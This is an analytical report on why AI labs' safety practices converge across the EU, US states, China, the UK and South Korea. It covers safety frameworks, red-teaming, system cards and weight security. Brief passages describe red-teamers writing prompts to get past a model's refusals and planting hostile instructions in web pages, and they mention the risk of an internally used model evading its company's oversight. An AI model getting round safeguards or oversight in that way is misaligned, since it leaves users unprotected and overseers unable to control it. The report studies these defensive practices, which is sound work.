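# Why AI safety practices converge across labs under very different legal regimes

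## The practices, the laws and the possible causes

AI safety practices are the steps that developers of large general-purpose AI models take to find, reduce or disclose the models' risks. They include publishing a policy on severe risks and protecting a model's files from theft. Developers in the United States, China, Europe, South Korea and the Gulf work under very different laws. The European Union can fine a developer 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, California can fine it a million dollars per violation, and the United Kingdom has no statute for such models. Yet many developers describe their practices in much the same words, and several adopted them before any law required them to.

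Convergence means that different developers' practices grow more alike over time, whether they get stricter or weaker. Its cause matters to lawmakers. If developers would test whether their models can help with biological weapons even without a law, because their own staff see the danger, then a law requiring the tests changes little. If they test because the law in one large market requires it, repealing that law could end the tests everywhere.

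Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta compared nine documents in *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The documents were six bills from American states, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments of May 2024 (voluntary pledges by sixteen developers, later twenty), and a model law proposed by the developer Anthropic. Four duties recur throughout: developers write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks of their models and take measures against those risks. The documents differ on which companies and models they cover, which risks count, and how much harm counts as a catastrophe. All six American bills cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits with little human control; the European code adds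 large-scale manipulation. The documents therefore agree more on procedure than on substance. The comparison also covers only texts, and only three of the six American bills have become law.

### Five practices

A **safety framework** is a developer's published policy on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do when it finds them. Its core is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. For example, a threshold might be the point at which a model gives a novice real help in making a pathogen. The developer tests each new model against the threshold and, if the model reaches it, adds safeguards or holds the model back. California's SB 53 now requires a framework to cover ten subjects, including the thresholds, the use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around the company's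 oversight (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

In **red-teaming**, testers try to make a model do harm to find its weaknesses. They write prompts meant to get past its refusals, plant hostile instructions in a web page that it will read, or give it tools and watch for misuse. Some testers are employees; others work for contractors, government institutes or non-profits. Developers can use the findings to improve training and filters, but findings that arrive in the last days before a launch change little except the launch documents. The EU's code therefore recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days of access, according to a comparison of the American state laws and the European rules by METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities.

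A **model card** is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its uses, limits and test results. A **system card** covers the whole product, including the filters and monitoring around the model. Outsiders learn what red-teamers found mainly through these cards. Legislators have built on the practice. SB 53 lets a developer put the required disclosures in a system card instead of a separate report, and the same clause appears in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

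In a **staged release**, a developer gives a model to a few vetted users first and widens access later. Tests never catch every misuse, so limiting early access reduces the damage while defenders prepare. In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos, a model that can find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, only to selected organisations. CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled that choice, and that another company might have chosen otherwise.

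**Weight security** protects a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, against theft. A thief could run the model without the developer's filters and account bans, so one theft can undo the other practices. Developers limit which employees can copy the files, watch outgoing traffic and isolate the machines that hold them. They publish only general accounts of these measures because details would help attackers, so outsiders can verify little. Of the nine documents in the CSIS comparison, only Anthropic's model law had no security duty.

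### The laws in December 2026

Legislators in several places use the number of arithmetic operations in a model's training as a rough stand-in for how capable, and therefore how dangerous, the model is. These numbers are written as powers of ten, so 10^26 operations is ten times as many as 10^25.

| Regime | Whom it binds | What it requires | Since when | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU; strictest duties above 10^25 operations or where the EU's AI Office designates a model | Model testing, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity; the voluntary Code adds a safety framework and a report on each model | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
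| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on each new model; report incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | 1 January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California | Nearly the same, with a more detailed framework and incident reports within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
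| Illinois, SB 315 | Same thresholds as California | Nearly the same, with incident reports within 72 hours and a yearly independent audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| US federal policy | No developer, by general statute | Voluntary government access to models before release | Executive order of June 2026 | None for staying out; export controls apply separately |
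| China, generative AI measures | Providers of generative AI services to the public in mainland China | Content rules; security assessment and algorithm filing for services that can sway public opinion; labels on AI-made content | 15 August 2023; labels 1 September 2025 | Warnings, suspension of the service, fines under cybersecurity and data laws |
| United Kingdom | No developer, by any statute specific to such models | Nothing; the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement | Institute founded November 2023 | None |
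| South Korea, AI Basic Act | AI businesses active in Korea; safety duties above 10^26 operations | Assess and reduce risks over the model's life; monitor incidents | 22 January 2026 | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000), after a grace period of at least a year |

The European regime has the heaviest sanctions, and they are new. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also make a developer take a model off the market, as Gao (高, 2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. An amendment to the Act, the AI Omnibus, delayed the rules on high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the enforcement date for general-purpose models. The Office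 sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

A developer may decline to sign the Code, as Meta did, but it still has to obey the Act. Under Commission guidelines quoted in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), such a developer must explain how its own measures meet the law and may face more requests for information than a signatory would. Signing is therefore less of a free choice than the word "voluntary" implies.

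California's law was the first of the three state laws, and the other two closely resemble it. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a substantial amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois followed in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a common regulatory model among the states. However, Illinois was the first state to require a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

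For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the European ceiling of 3 percent is $600 million, or 600 times the most California can collect for one violation.

Federal policy is harder to classify. The executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. But on 12 June, according to CSIS, the government also used export controls to bar people without US citizenship from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic had to withdraw both until 1 July, according to "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing ..." (Lawfare, October 2026). Developers that saw this happen to a rival may treat the voluntary scheme as closer to mandatory.

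A developer's home law is the law that applies where it is based, and its market law is the law that applies where it sells. Anthropic's home law includes California's SB 53, and its market law includes the EU's AI Act. For the French developer Mistral, the two are largely the same.

### What could make developers alike

Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) why organisations in the same field come to resemble one another, a process sociologists call "isomorphism". They named three mechanisms, which Endacott and Leonardi summarise in *Artificial Intelligence as an Endogenous Mechanism of Institutional Isomorphism*.

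Coercive pressure comes from those a firm depends on. Governments are the clearest example, but investors and customers can also apply it without a law. Developers spend heavily on chips long before they earn the money back, which gives investors a chance to set conditions. A bank buying access to a model can refuse to sign a contract without evidence of good security.

Developers tend to imitate one another when nobody knows the right answer. In 2023 there was no agreed test for whether a model gives dangerous help to someone planning a poisoning, and no agreement on what test result should cause concern. A developer that borrowed a rival's published policy at least had a policy to show critics.

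Safety researchers spread professional norms between companies. They read the same papers, meet at the same conferences and, when they change employers, take their views of a responsible launch with them. Staff also have bargaining power because they are scarce and can quit. Outsiders will often be unable to tell whether a company tests its models to follow its researchers' norms or to keep them from leaving.

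The **Brussels effect**, a term coined by the legal scholar Anu Bradford, is the spread of one large market's rules abroad because firms find a single standard cheaper than several. Bradford's conditions include a market too big to abandon, a regulator able to enforce strict rules, and a product that is expensive to make in separate versions. AI models meet the last condition only in part. A developer trains a large model once, at great cost, so safety work done during training reaches every customer. But the developer can easily limit regulatory reports to one jurisdiction and vary release dates between jurisdictions. If the Brussels effect is at work, it should most affect how developers build and test models and least affect what they file with regulators.

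Legislators can also import rules directly. In February 2026 a state senator introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill under which a developer could meet the state's requirements by agreeing to be bound by the EU's. In July Illinois enacted a different bill, which offers a comparable option only for equivalent federal rules.

Caroli and Mehta doubt that the laws are alike because of the EU. They argue that the laws coevolved, with the same people and companies involved everywhere between 2023 and 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, backed California's failed SB 1047 and then chaired a working group for the EU's code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice-chair of another such group and co-wrote the expert report behind SB 53. The argument is persuasive about who took part, but it doesn't settle how companies respond to the laws.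 Even if the laws developed together, a developer could still apply the strictest one worldwide because that is simpler.

Fear of future law is a separate cause. Before any legislature votes, a developer may adopt a practice to show that a statute is unnecessary, or to make sure that the eventual statute requires what the developer already does. Anthropic published its model law explicitly to inform legislators. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to build in a full shutdown. Amid opposition from industry, legislators removed compulsory outside evaluation from both SB 53 and RAISE before the final texts. CSIS concludes that the bills that passed were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice. Resemblance between a law and company practice is therefore hard to interpret, because the law may have shaped the practice or may have been enacted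 because it matched it.

The simplest alternative to all of these explanations is that **the same danger suggests the same remedy**. Engineers in Hangzhou and San Francisco who see a model write working attack code don't need a regulator or a competitor to tell them to check it before release. This explains why labs share the practice of testing, but it doesn't explain why documents share arbitrary details, which happens because someone copied them. For example, President Biden's 2023 executive order used the figure of 10^26 operations and most of the state bills repeat it, although the danger gives no reason to choose that number over half or twice as many.

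### Four tests of cause

Four questions help to separate these causes, because each cause leads to a different set of answers. Did the practice come before the law? Does it follow the law of the lab's home country or the law of the markets where it sells? Is it more thorough where pressure is stronger? Does it continue after the pressure ends?

| Cause | Practice before law? | Home or market law? | Deepest where | When the pressure ends |
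|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home law in force | No | Home | Enforcement at home is strict | Fades after repeal |
| Brussels effect | Not before the foreign law | Market | The strict market brings in much revenue | Fades if the developer leaves that market |
| Fear of future law | Yes | Whichever law looms | Legislators are close to acting | Fades when bills fail |
| Investors and customers | Yes | Neither | They ask for proof | Fades when they stop asking |
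| Imitation of rivals | Yes, after a leader moves | Neither | Rivals publish enough to copy | Weakens when the leader weakens |
| Professional norms | Yes | Neither | Safety staff are many and hard to replace | Lasts while those staff stay |
| Shared danger | Yes, once models are able enough | Neither | Models are most capable | Lasts as long as the danger |

Safety frameworks existed before SB 53. The bill's findings state that major developers "have already voluntarily established" them as "an industry best practice", and New York's legislators repeated the sentence almost word for word. Both legislatures justified a legal duty by adding that not all developers report consistently or sufficiently. Developers may still have adopted the frameworks because they feared future laws. When they signed the Seoul commitments, governments had been negotiating with them and the EU's AI Act was about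 to become law.

The effects of home law and market law are hard to separate for the best-known companies, because OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI all come under SB 53 and have all signed at least the safety chapter of the EU's code. Provisions that appear in only one law provide better evidence. The European code lists harmful manipulation among the risks that a signatory must assess, and the American state laws do not. If a Californian developer assesses manipulation for users everywhere, market law is the most likely reason. Companies outside a law's reach also provide evidence. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) observed that the latest models of the Chinese developer DeepSeek fell below California's compute threshold, so SB 53 was not the cause of any practices DeepSeek shared with its American rivals at that time.

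A safety practice is deep, rather than merely documented, when it starts early, gives outsiders real access and sometimes changes the decision to release. Comparisons of depth across companies are confounded because the thresholds in these laws are based on computing power and, in the states, also on revenue. The developers under the strictest duties are therefore also the richest, with the most capable models and the largest safety teams. If they test more thoroughly, the cause may be the law, the danger of their models or the size of their budgets. Comparisons work best between companies of similar size and capability that face different pressure.

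The best test of whether a practice depends on legal pressure would be to see if it survives when the pressure ends, but legal pressure rarely ends everywhere at once. In 2025, President Trump's administration dropped Biden's approach and set out to remove regulation that it considered burdensome. A practice that developers followed only out of fear of Washington should have weakened then. But California passed SB 53 the same year, and the EU's duties took effect that August, so developers were always under legal pressure from somewhere. Because that remaining pressure could explain why a practice lasted, a practice that weakened is more informative.

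### Paper and conduct

These tests can mislead if they track only documents. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that many organisations adopt formal structures because others expect them, and gain legitimacy by doing so whether or not the structures help with the work. When an expected structure gets in the way of daily work, the organisation keeps the structure on paper but lets the work depart from it. Organisation theorists call this decoupling, and it lasts longest where nobody inspects the work.

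Singer and Phillips-Robins explain that SB 53 does not prescribe which tests or standards a safety framework must contain; the developer writes its own and then has to follow it. Illinois auditors will check whether the company wrote, published and followed its framework and issued the required reports. METR stresses that the auditors need not judge whether the models are safe. A company could therefore pass the audit by faithfully following a thin framework.

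Convergence in what labs do needs separate evidence from convergence in their documents. Company ratings offer some. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities tied to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. But such an index depends largely on disclosure, so a firm that tests without reporting it scores like one that does not test. Actions that require some sacrifice from the developer are better evidence, such as delaying a launch because of a test result, turning away a paying customer, or giving an outside evaluator access to the model before its safeguards are added. Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos from the general public is evidence of this kind, though it is one decision by one company.

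Legally requiring developers to follow their own frameworks should narrow the gap between what they write and what they do, since violations now carry a fine. Developers can narrow it by improving their testing to match the framework, or by making the framework vaguer until their existing testing is enough. SB 53 allows the second option if the developer publishes the new version, with a justification, within thirty days.

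## Safety frameworks: twelve companies before any law required them

METR proposed the safety framework in 2023, according to its own *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first such policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework later that year, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024, though no statute required any of these documents.

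On 21 May 2024 the United Kingdom and South Korea turned the idea into a pledge, the Seoul commitments, announced at a summit they hosted together. Each signatory promised to publish a framework before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) requires signatories to set thresholds at which a risk would be "intolerable" and explain how they will stay below them. In the extreme, they must not develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot contain, though the text provides for no inspector or penalty.

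Nvidia, the coding start-up Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline (MLex, 2025). By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework. Nine of the twelve are American, and the others are Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, archived every public version of the frameworks and still counted the same twelve developers in September 2026.

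| Date | Safety frameworks | Laws |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first | No law requires one |
| Late 2023 | OpenAI | EU still negotiating its AI Act |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen developers promise one at Seoul | California's legislature considering SB 1047 |
| During 2024 | Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver | EU publishes the AI Act on 12 July; California's governor vetoes SB 1047; South Korea passes its AI Basic Act on 26 December |
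| During 2025 | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia, most of them near the 10 February deadline | EU duties begin on 2 August; California's governor signs SB 53 on 29 September |
| January 2026 | No new developer | SB 53 takes effect on 1 January, the Korean act on 22 January |
| September 2026 | Still twelve developers, with 43 versions among them | EU able to impose fines since 2 August |

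### Nine elements in twelve documents

METR looked for nine elements in each of the twelve frameworks as they stood in December 2025.

| Element | Frameworks that have it | Developers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | None |
| Accountability measures | 12 | None |
| A plan for updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Weight security | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
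| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Set times for testing | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full ability | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |

If all twelve frameworks included all nine elements, the total would be 108. The actual total is 89, or 82 percent, which is a lot of agreement for documents written under such different laws.

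The total makes the frameworks look slightly stronger than they are. The three elements that all twelve share are also the easiest to promise, since a developer need only describe an internal review and promise to revise the policy from time to time. Without those three, the frameworks fill 53 of 72 entries, or 74 percent. The sample also leaves out the eight developers that signed at Seoul but never published a framework. If they count as blanks, the overall share across all twenty signatories falls to 49 percent.

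The gaps in these frameworks don't correspond to where the companies are based. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 have all nine elements. G42 matches the leading Californian companies even though Abu Dhabi, where it is based, has no comparable law, while Cohere, in Canada, has only four elements.

### The same documents, graded

SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, studied the same twelve developers and reached a much bleaker conclusion. It graded the frameworks on 65 weighted criteria that it adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 33 for OpenAI and 34 for Anthropic, with a median of 18.

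Both results can be true because METR recorded whether an element was present, while SaferAI graded how specific and firm the text was. SaferAI gives a developer fewer points for writing that it "may" call in outside experts than for writing that it "will". METR found accountability in all twelve frameworks, but eight of them scored zero when SaferAI looked for a senior executive in charge of risk, and only G42 described a full management committee for it. Nine frameworks have capability thresholds, but eight of the twelve developers scored 10 percent or less for putting numbers on them. Microsoft has every element on METR's list, but SaferAI gave it only 18 percent.

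SaferAI also calculated what a developer would score if it adopted the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion. It would score 54 percent, three times the median. This counts against the theory that developers copy one another, because the better provisions are public and most competitors haven't adopted them. On governance, which covers who decides and who checks the decision, the same approach would bring a developer to 75 percent, against a median of 20. Developers seem to have copied the outline of a framework much more than its clauses. The best clauses may also be less impressive than they look. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score belongs to a company outside the leading five, and a company with weaker models can promise more because it is less likely to have to act on the promise.

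A developer that ignores its own detailed promises can still score well with SaferAI, as it can in other ratings that depend on disclosure. SaferAI grades against an ideal, so a score of 18 percent doesn't mean that a developer does 18 percent of what safety requires. The grading involves judgment, and SaferAI had helped write the G42 framework that it ranked third. Other raters order the companies differently. SaferAI put Meta one point above Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, which looks at conduct beyond the framework, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

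### One threshold in four versions

Eleven of the twelve frameworks, all except Cohere's, cover biological weapons, so this is the easiest threshold to compare. The versions below come from the texts METR collected in December 2025. OpenAI has two levels for this risk, and the table gives the lower one.

| Developer | Whom the model helps | What it helps them do | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|
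| Anthropic | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and use, a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | No baseline in the threshold |
| OpenAI | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | Reliably produce and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Other public research and tools |
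| G42 | One person with introductory biology | Develop a biological weapon | No baseline in the threshold |

All four developers worry about near-beginners whom a model makes dangerous. The danger itself could explain this shared concern, since experts can already do harm without a model. But the differences between the developers' thresholds matter when one of them has to decide about a real model. Suppose a new model helps a biology student far more than the tools of 2021 did, but no more than free models already online. It crosses OpenAI's threshold but may not cross Amazon's, if Amazon counts other companies' models among the public tools. In that case, Amazon's threshold gets harder to reach each time a competitor releases a better model.

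Other developers chose a different kind of measure. Google DeepMind asks whether the model's help would add "expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. xAI requires its model to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted biology and chemistry questions on a test. That requirement limits how often the model's refusals fail, but it doesn't measure what the model could do for someone who got past them.

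Cyberattacks show the same pattern. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) points out that one model could reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's, because OpenAI's depends on what the model can do and Google DeepMind's on how much harm would result. Anthropic put off defining a cyber threshold in 2025, then dropped the category from its policy in February 2026. No one could have predicted from the policy that, two months later, Anthropic would take the year's most prominent cyber precaution and withhold Mythos from the public because of the model's hacking ability.

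Anthropic and Naver, on different continents, both used a calendar interval and a growth multiple to decide when to assess their models, a similarity that is harder to explain by the danger itself. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a full assessment once a model was four times ahead on "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better methods, or once six months of smaller improvements had built up. Naver promised an assessment every three months, or sooner if performance had risen sixfold. Engineers could have scheduled tests in many ways, so the similarity suggests a common source, even though the companies picked different numbers.

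### The February 2025 deadline

Ten of the original sixteen signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, missed at least part of their pledge, according to The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog that graded them after the deadline. Anthropic received the best grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, breaks the result down into six companies that met the commitments, four that partly met them and six that fell short.

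Bad publicity was the only penalty for companies that fell short, and it influenced some more than others. xAI put out a draft on the day of the deadline and published a fuller version in August. But METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, still showed six signatories without a framework in December 2025: Mistral, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices instead of publishing a framework, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

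Together, these lists allow a comparison of companies within the same country. In South Korea, Naver published a framework for severe risks and Samsung did not. In the Emirates, G42 published one and the Technology Innovation Institute did not. In the United States, Anthropic published one and Inflection did not. The companies in each pair have the same home law, so home law can't explain why only one of them published a framework. Their businesses do differ. Samsung mainly sells devices, and the Technology Innovation Institute is a research body that gives its models away.

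### Why the frameworks spread

The early frameworks came before any law required them, so a legal duty can't have caused them, but government pressure could have. At least five developers (Amazon, Cohere, Meta, Microsoft and xAI) first published theirs in February 2025, close to the deadline that the British and Korean governments had arranged. If each developer had been responding only to the danger of its own models, the dates would have followed the models' abilities and been spread over months or years, instead of clustering around a summit. Seven companies had also shared safety policies just before the first summit in the series, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, according to MLex.

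The first companies to adopt safety frameworks probably had different reasons from those that followed. Anthropic and OpenAI adopted theirs before the Seoul pledge, so their possible reasons include professional norms, shared danger and the wish to get ahead of legislation. Most of the others timed their frameworks to the pledge and probably adopted them because of it.

Legislation was already under discussion when the companies made the pledge. In the UK Government press release announcing it, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Yoshua Bengio said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that it helped "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". Developers kept publishing safety frameworks after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but the governor had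 also convened a working group to design a replacement, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis. Their continued publication therefore doesn't show whether they were motivated by the pledge or by fear of future law.

A few non-profits also spread the format between companies. METR proposed the idea, catalogued the resulting frameworks and then released a free template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which any developer may copy without permission. METR based it mainly on the EU's Code of Practice and partly on its own list of common elements. SaferAI advised G42. Professional norms would be expected to spread this way, and it is a plausible reason why G42's framework resembles Anthropic's. The 82 percent figure is also less surprising because METR was partly measuring how far its own idea had spread.

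Developers filled in the shared outline differently. When Cohere signed at Seoul, its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, spoke of misinformation, data security, bias and keeping humans in the loop, and urged signatories to put the most likely risks first. Cohere's framework reflects those priorities. It covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, which are risks that Cohere's business customers would recognise. It sets aside radiological and nuclear risks and self-replicating models because Cohere considers the research behind such fears immature. Cohere wrote a framework because of the pledge, but it did not adopt Anthropic's view of the danger.

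Competition also influenced the frameworks. Google DeepMind wrote that its measures would protect society only if all relevant organisations offered similar protection. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all left room to consider what competitors do when judging their own safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 policy, for instance, allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer had already released an equally dangerous model without them. Under clauses like these, a leading developer that changes its standards gives the others either a higher standard to match or permission to lower their own.

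### Revisions since 2025

The number of developers with a framework stopped growing, but the documents kept changing. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. It also judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth" because some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear decision-making authority. In October Meta revised its framework again and renamed it the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework.

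Safety frameworks could grow longer even as developers weakened their existing commitments. Zhu traced individual commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers. Of 306 substantive changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Developers loosened promises to pause, among others. They also added 173 new commitments. Zhu designed the coding scheme and used AI models to apply and check it, with no second human coder. However, two other models re-coded a sample and also classified most changes as weakenings.

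For 64 percent of the changes in revisions that came with an explanation, the explanation did not make clear which commitment had changed and in which direction. The figure was 70 percent for changes that weakened a commitment and 52 percent for those that strengthened one. Zhu takes the difference as a sign of decoupling, since a company that displays a policy to outsiders has reason to advertise what it adds and keep quiet about what it loosens. Zhu does not claim that anyone hid the changes on purpose.

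Companies often removed numbers when they revised their frameworks. Google DeepMind had described one danger level for automated AI research as progress at, for example, twice the rate of 2020 to 2024, but the later version refers only to "historical rates". Anthropic dropped its fourfold trigger in 2026, although it now promises risk reports every three to six months. The same year, Naver replaced its quarterly tests and sixfold trigger with assessments before and after launch. Anthropic's and Naver's rules had been similar, and the two companies dropped them within months of each other.

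At least one developer moved closer to the law by weakening a commitment. Microsoft had committed to discussing improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, saying it was aligning the schedule with regulatory obligations. Twelve months is the longest interval the EU's code allows.

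## Red-teaming and system cards: practices carried by staff and shared testers

Model cards and red-teaming are older than safety frameworks. Both began as customs among researchers, and no summit set a deadline for adopting them. They are therefore a better place to look for the influence of professional norms than the frameworks that clustered around the February 2025 deadline.

### From model cards to system cards

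Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which they presented at a conference in January 2019. They wanted people choosing between models to be able to compare them on ethics as well as accuracy, and they wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people, so that a good average could not hide poor results for one group. Their template has nine sections, including training data, evaluation data and ethical considerations, according to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022). Mitchell's team filled in two example cards, one for a program that detects smiles and one for a program that detects toxic comments.

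OpenAI published a short card for its language model GPT-2 in 2019 and another for GPT-3 in 2020. Mitchell left Google in 2021 and joined Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download. Hugging Face now offers a tool for writing cards and a guidebook on their structure. *What's documented in AI* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 cards, found that having a card moderately increased a model's downloads, so developers who share their models have a small commercial reason to write cards.

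OpenAI's system card for the image generator DALL-E 2, published in April 2022, was an early example of the wider format. Its card for GPT-4 in March 2023 ran to about sixty pages, mostly on what red-teamers had found and what OpenAI had done about it. Anthropic called its documents model cards until 2025, when it switched to "system card", while Google DeepMind kept the older name. All three companies' cards now report tests of whether their models can help with biological weapons and cyberattacks.

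### Red-teaming before the laws

The term "red team" comes from Cold War exercises in which American officers played the enemy, the "red" side. Computer security specialists borrowed it for people who break into a system with its owner's permission.

Developers' own researchers brought the method to language models. In February 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at DeepMind published *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They had one model write test questions for a chatbot and used a classifier to find tens of thousands of offensive replies. That August, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic published *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They had paid people to attack models by hand, and they released the resulting 38,961 attacks for others to study. Perez had joined Anthropic in between and is an author of both papers. OpenAI then recruited more than fifty outside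 experts to attack GPT-4 before its release.

OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had been working on red-teaming for a year or more when seven American developers promised the White House, in July 2023, that they would have their models red-teamed and report on the models' limits. Those promises do little to explain why the work began. Fear of future law is also a weak explanation for work done in early 2022, because the EU's draft AI Act, as the European Commission proposed it in 2021, contained no rules for general-purpose models. The remaining explanations are professional norms, shared danger, and commercial worry about chatbots that insult people.

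### Staff who change employers

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in late 2020 and early 2021. Dario Amodei had led research there, Daniela Amodei had led safety and policy, and Jack Clark had led policy. They had been involved in OpenAI's 2019 decision to release GPT-2 in stages, so Anthropic began with people who already had views on how to release a risky model.

Safety leaders kept moving between labs afterwards. Jan Leike worked at DeepMind, then co-led a large alignment team at OpenAI, and left for Anthropic in May 2024 after complaining publicly that OpenAI was neglecting safety. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed in August. Others moved from developers to the organisations that test their models. Paul Christiano led a safety team at OpenAI, then founded the research centre where METR began, and later headed AI safety at the US government's testing institute. Beth Barnes,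 who founded METR, had also worked at OpenAI.

Staff who move between labs mostly go to Anthropic. In 2025, engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's engineers were to leave for OpenAI, and for DeepMind the ratio was almost eleven to one, according to Fortune (2025), citing a report by the venture capital firm SignalFire. Figures from the data firm Zeki, published in Fortune (2026), show that Anthropic hired 22 research and advanced engineering staff in 2025 for each one who left, against 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. In the same data, Google DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in mid-2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

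These counts cover all engineers and researchers, so they are weak evidence about safety staff in particular. They also weaken the claim that Anthropic's former employees spread its practices, since few people have left the company. Staff who join Anthropic bring habits from OpenAI and DeepMind. Staff movement explains red-teaming better than it explains safety frameworks, because all three companies took up red-teaming within about a year, while most of the frameworks followed the Seoul pledge.

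California law makes much of this movement possible. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which descends from an 1872 statute, voids most contracts that would stop an employee from joining a competitor. Courts in Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, can enforce such contracts if they are reasonable. Trade secret law still forbids researchers in California to take documents or code to a new employer, but they keep their sense of what a proper test looks like. Section 16600 therefore helps make developers' safety practices alike, even though it wasn't written with AI in mind and no safety regulator enforces it. A country that copied SB 53 but let employers enforce non-compete clauses might get the same paperwork but less of the shared practice.

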